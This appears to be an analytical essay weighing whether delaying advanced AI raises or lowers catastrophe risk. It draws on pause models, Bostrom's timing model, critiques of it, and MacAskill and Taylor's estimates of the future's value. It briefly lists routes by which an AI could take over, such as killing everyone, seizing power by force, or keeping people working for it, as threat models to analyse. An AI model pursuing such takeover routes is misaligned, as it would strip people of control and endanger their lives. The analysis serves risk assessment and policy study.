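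As AI replaces human participation, each institution has less reason to look after people. These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money without human workers could use it to lobby for rules that favour AI even more, and AI-made media could make those rules seem normal. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies might become like one that lives on oil and can ignore its citizens. Anyone who held back would fall behind competitors, so the process could continue even if most people disliked it. According to the paper, this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, or even extinction.

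Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the paper, was sceptical of this, assuming developers can cheaply get each AI to do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems how to protect their interests, and act on the advice. People can also keep their property and votes after their work is no longer needed. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is only partly reassuring, because the officials and police who uphold pensioners' rights are people too, and most of them expect to be pensioners one day. Still, the example suggests that people can lose their jobs without losing their influence, and that a loss of influence needs more explanation than a loss of jobs.

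If the paper is right, a long period in which AI can replace most workers is dangerous in itself. Longer timelines don't necessarily produce such a period, since AI might stay too weak to replace many people until shortly before it becomes superhuman. Governments could create one, though, by freezing AI at a level where it can already do most office jobs. Companies would then have years to reorganise around it, but voters would also have that time to notice and object, and they would still have much of their power at the start.

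The stock of machines therefore matters a great deal for some routes to catastrophe and hardly at all for others.

| Route | How far it depends on the stock of robots and automated systems |
|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and carries on without them | Heavily, unless it can build what it needs quickly beforehand |
| An AI takes control and keeps people working for it | Partly, because control is easier when it needs fewer people |
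| An AI seizes power by force | Mostly on autonomous weapons, or on soldiers it can persuade |
| Institutions gradually stop needing people | On automation of work in general, including office work that needs no robots |
| A person or an AI releases a deadly pathogen without caring what happens to AI afterwards | Hardly at all |

How much a pause would add to the number of robots depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about what holds robots back. If the problem is the models that control them, a pause that also covered those models would keep robots clumsy, and companies would have little reason to buy millions of them. If the problem is their hardware, engineers could spend the pause improving hands and motors, and a stronger AI would have better robots to use when the pause ended. A cap on only the largest training runs might do little to slow either kind of progress, because a model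 that controls a robot can be much smaller than a frontier language model.

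## Weighing the dangers of delay against the benefits of preparation

A pause that gives engineers years to build better robots also gives safety researchers years to work. Delay lowers the risk of catastrophe if what people learn and build in the extra time reduces the risk by more than the extra time and worse conditions increase it.

In the earlier example, doubling a takeoff from 18 to 36 months raised the total hazard from 0.38 to 0.56. To cancel the increase, preparation during the extra months has to cut the hazard by

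1 − 0.38/0.56 = 32 percent

If the longer takeoff halves the hazard, the total hazard falls to 0.28 and the chance of catastrophe to 24.4 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for the shorter takeoff. If the state hazard is 0.001 a month instead of 0.01, the longer takeoff only has to cut the hazard by about 8 percent to break even.

The 32 percent cut is an average over the whole takeoff. If the knowledge arrives only after half of the hazard has passed, it has to cut the remaining hazard by 64 percent. The required cut would also be larger if there were more actors and smaller leads. If these raised the longer takeoff's hazard by a quarter, to 0.70, preparation would have to cut it by 46 percent.

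A delay before takeoff adds less risk for preparation to offset. At the starting hazard in Gan's scenario, waiting five years adds 0.14 to a takeoff hazard of 1.39, so preparation has to make takeoff about 10 percent less dangerous to compensate. If worsening conditions raised the takeoff hazard by a quarter during those five years, preparation would have to cut that higher hazard by 28 percent.

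### How productive safety research has to be

Gan infers how much hazard a month of safety research removes, since nobody has measured it, from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan models that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with computing power held constant and the usual 5 percent of it going to safety research. For the chance of catastrophe to fall that far, each month of the pause must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months cut the hazard of takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493, while waiting adds only 0.018.

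This "fitted" productivity is therefore a guess about research derived from a guess about regulation. The table applies Gan's formula to lower productivity values and keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The last column shows the increase in later hazard, from any worsening of conditions, that would cancel the benefit of the pause.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause | Worsening that would cancel the benefit |
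|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 40% | 2.8 times |
| Half | 57% | 1.7 times |
| A quarter | 67% | 1.3 times |
| A tenth | 72% | 1.09 times |
| Zero | 76% | None needed |

It is easy to imagine one year of extra competition and proliferation raising the danger of takeoff by 9 percent, but hard to see how it could nearly triple it. So anyone who thinks a short, early pause would backfire has to believe either that safety research is very unproductive or that the pause would do great damage in some other way.

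A developer could also use the year more intensively. In a policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer stops at the start of takeoff and puts all of its computing power into safety research for 12 months. It then follows its original path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for that and the rest for safety research. Research has diminishing returns, so 20 times the usual computing power makes it only about 2.7 times as fast. Even so, at the fitted research productivity, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At 0.69 times that productivity, the chance is 8 percent under the policy and would be higher than 75 percent at full speed.

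Gan picks out 0.69 because it is the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps two promises. The monthly chance of catastrophe never rises above about 5 percent, and no level of capability arrives more than a year late, which is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Below 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises:

1. The final model's state hazard is 57 times too high without any safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
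2. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the developer spends all of its computing power on safety. That makes 17.2 months.
3. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the year of delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, even 30 months of nothing but safety research isn't enough.

Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work.

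A regulator has to choose a rule without knowing which case is true. Suppose it enforces the same limit on monthly risk by slowing the developer down as much as necessary. The limit requires 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. The United States might keep its lead in the first case, but would probably lose it in the others.

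Learn-then-replay also leaves customers without computing power for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Another version learns for 7.5 months and serves some customers afterwards, which reduces the loss to 4.1 percent but leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity. No company would volunteer for the 30-month version, and few governments would impose it, so the 2 percent figure is closer to a limit on what preparation could achieve than to a forecast.

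Gan tried several rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause near the start with extra safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. Rules that cause most of their delay late in takeoff could help or harm. For example, a limit on monthly risk lowered the chance by as much as 74 points or raised it by as much as 24, depending on the assumptions. These results are for a single developer with no rival, the case where slowing down looks best.

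### When the extra months should fall

A later pause keeps a stronger model in use and also leaves less hazard for new knowledge to reduce. This table shows how fast researchers must learn for a short pause to break even, calculated with Gan's formulas. The calculation assumes that after the pause the developer continues exactly as it would have without one.

| Month of takeoff in which the pause starts | Cut in later hazard needed per month of pause |
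|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 4.8% |
| 17 | 24% |

Researchers working at the fitted rate of 8.3 percent a month learn enough to offset state hazard until almost month 16. At the start of takeoff, they could be about one-fiftieth as productive and still offset it. Before takeoff, even less learning is required. The case against longer timelines would then have to rest mostly on proliferation and the other changes in the world.

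But early research may also achieve less. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and some lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety. If productivity triples during takeoff, the best time to start is still the beginning. If half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time is month 2, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. If both are true, the best time is month 9, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. On these numbers, starting too early does little harm compared with starting too late, which can be disastrous.

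Bostrom gives more weight to time late in development, because he expects a burst of safety progress once developers have a finished AGI that they haven't yet put to general use. Researchers can then test the real system and get its help. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what remains in the next five.

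In Bostrom's model, catastrophe means that AI kills everyone. Suppose AGI is five years away and would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if developers released it with today's safety knowledge. Bostrom finds that the best pause, once AGI exists, is 1.3 years. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. If the arrival of near-AGI systems doubled everyone's yearly chance of dying, for instance through new weapons, the best pause in the 95 percent case would shrink from five years to 1.3 years.

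The length of the pause could depend on what developers find in tests. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, regular testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, developers release AGI about two years sooner because of good results, and the average risk rises by 1.5 percentage points. The tests are useful only if someone is willing to act on a bad result.

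### Why Bostrom would hurry before pausing

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the time before AGI. If AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the ten years and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes his general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In Bostrom's model, later AI is less dangerous. Safety researchers make some progress during the ten years, so waiting for AGI and then pausing leaves a 16 percent chance of extinction, compared with 26 percent under the hurried plan. The hurried plan still scores better because the model counts only the interests of people now alive, many of whom would die during the ten years.

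Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, provided the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

A simpler version of the model, in which safety improves at a constant rate, shows how much depends on counting only people now alive. If the initial risk is *p*, safety research reduces it at rate *r* a year, and waiting carries a yearly hazard *b* of some other catastrophe, the wait that minimises the total chance of catastrophe is

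wait = ln[*p*(*r* + *b*) / *b*] / *r*

If the risk from launching AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the best wait in Bostrom's calculation is 9.4 years, with a launch at 19 percent risk. He counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5 percent a year, as the harm of waiting. Someone who wants only to avoid catastrophe, and who puts other catastrophic risks at 0.1 percent a year, should wait about 38 years and launch at just under 1 percent. If those other risks total 1 percent a year, the wait is about 17 years. The difference between 9 and 38 years comes entirely from which harms of waiting are counted, though safety research probably couldn't keep reducing the risk at that pace for 38 years, and Bostrom expects it to slow down.

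Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left that for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises him for this. Häggström says Bostrom is among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, and he was dismayed that Bostrom, known for arguing on behalf of vast numbers of future people, had left them out. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown conclusions that readers are bound to take as advice.

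Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents the people it does count, most of whom would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everybody in 2030. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, but the paper doesn't discuss consent. He worries most that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

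A commenter on the forum version added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad. Most people may have those priorities, but that doesn't make extinction less likely.

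These objections don't refute the idea of a safety burst. Someone who rejects Bostrom's premise can still agree that the first year with a finished AGI would be unusually valuable, and try to make sure that developers use that year. But they have no reason within his model to hurry towards AGI. Any argument that hurrying reduces risk has to rest on dangers he leaves out of the calculation, such as developers' leads shrinking until the pause becomes impossible.

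### What the future would be worth without a takeover

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's January 2026 note, compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated the chance that each would lead to a future close to the best possible, given that AI doesn't take over. To get each estimate, they multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes success on the earlier ones.

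| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
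| **Value of the future** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

**Concentration of power** means that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, with a 22 percent chance of a coup if it does. China has a 10 percent chance of gaining that advantage, and power then becomes extremely concentrated about half the time. Together, these give about a 24 percent chance of extreme concentration. By 2045, the risk of an American coup falls to 7 percent, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 50 percent. MacAskill uses similar reasoning and thinks the chance that any country dominates falls from 90 percent in 2027 to 60 percent in 2045.

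The figures for **other catastrophes**, namely war and biological weapons, are those from the discussion of proliferation. MacAskill notes that they have little effect on the result.

The people with power must have values that would lead them, after enough reflection, to something close to the best future. Taylor fears that a very early takeoff would lock in hasty choices. MacAskill's figures are much lower because he gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian views would qualify.

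Society could still fail at reflection and bargaining by suppressing important ideas, letting AI-made propaganda corrupt people's values, or missing deals that would benefit everyone. Taylor worries more about such propaganda in 2045. MacAskill is particularly unsure here, and considers whether state control of information would protect people from AI-made propaganda.

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, but this doesn't change the order of the dates. Both rate 2035 highest, roughly 30 to 50 percent above 2027.

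Most of this table is about how good the future would be, and a future can fall far short of the best without human extinction or loss of control to AI. The second row is the most relevant to catastrophe. If the chance of an AI takeover is 25 percent in 2027, a drop to 23.4 percent on Taylor's figures, or 22.6 percent on MacAskill's, would offset the added danger from war and pandemics by 2045.

The authors expect the chance of takeover to fall with longer timelines, though they give no number. That fall could make up for a less valuable future. If the chance were 50 percent for AI arriving in 2027, arrival in 2045 would be equally good overall with a chance of 25 percent under Taylor's published values, or 49 percent under MacAskill's.

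MacAskill and Taylor describe many of the inputs as guesses they can't fully explain. Before doing the exercise, they thought longer timelines would probably lead to a better future, and they changed their minds mainly because of China's growing chance of dominance. They warn that they could easily rank 2027 first using a slightly different model, or the same model on another day.

### The mechanisms side by side

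| Mechanism | Effect of later arrival on risk | Kind of delay | Strength of evidence | What would offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer exposure to existing AI | Raises it | Both | Good that some danger exists, very poor on its size | Safety learning, better containment |
| Longer exposure to pandemics and war | Raises it slightly | Both | Expert guesses | Biodefence, better relations between states |
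| Hardware overhang | Could raise or lower it | Mainly imposed | Models and indirect evidence from chess | Limits on chipmaking, lifting restrictions gradually |
| Algorithmic overhang | Probably raises it | Imposed, or unforced if one idea is missing | Poor, with estimates that differ enormously | Restricting research as well as training |
| Slower takeoff | Probably lowers it | Mainly unforced | Plausible reasoning, few data | A sudden breakthrough would remove the benefit |
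| Proliferation | Raises it | Both | Good on falling costs, weak on catastrophe | Monitoring of large clusters, screening of DNA orders |
| Tighter races | Probably raises it | Both, especially if AI arrives after China makes its own advanced chips | Models and forecasts | Verified agreements, export controls |
| Less careful leaders | Probably raises it | Both, and worse if only careful developers stop | Mixed record from 2025 and 2026 | Laws that bind every developer |
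| Less readable AI | Raises it | Mainly unforced | Good on the recent decline, weak on a new paradigm | Rules on design, better interpretability |
| More robots and automation | Raises it for some routes to catastrophe | Both | Good counts, disputed importance | Manual backups, separate control systems |
| Safety research and institutions | Lowers it | Both | Strong reasons to expect some benefit, no measurement of its size | Research that fails or doesn't transfer would remove the benefit |

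Counting the rows would be a bad way to weigh them because proliferation, races and leadership overlap heavily. A single newcomer can add to the number of actors, shrink the lead and care less about safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with today's developers and 35 percent if a careless newcomer catches up, and that a ten-year delay creates a 40 percent chance of the newcomer catching up. The delay then adds 6 percentage points of risk. Someone who estimated the three mechanisms separately might find 6 points for each and add 18, counting the danger from the same company three times.

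The benefits also overlap. A slower takeoff is safer partly because it gives researchers more time to work with strong models. Adding the benefit of a slower takeoff to a separate estimate of what those researchers achieve can therefore count the same protection twice.

Some of the dangers are also unlikely to occur together. For example, a large hardware overhang is mostly a risk of imposed delay, while a switch to less readable AI is mostly a risk of unforced delay. Describing one particular delay in full and estimating its total risk is therefore better than adding up everything that might go wrong with delays in general. This approach also captures combinations that are worse than their parts, such as a newcomer that catches up by choosing an unreadable design and then leaves the established companies too little time to test their own.
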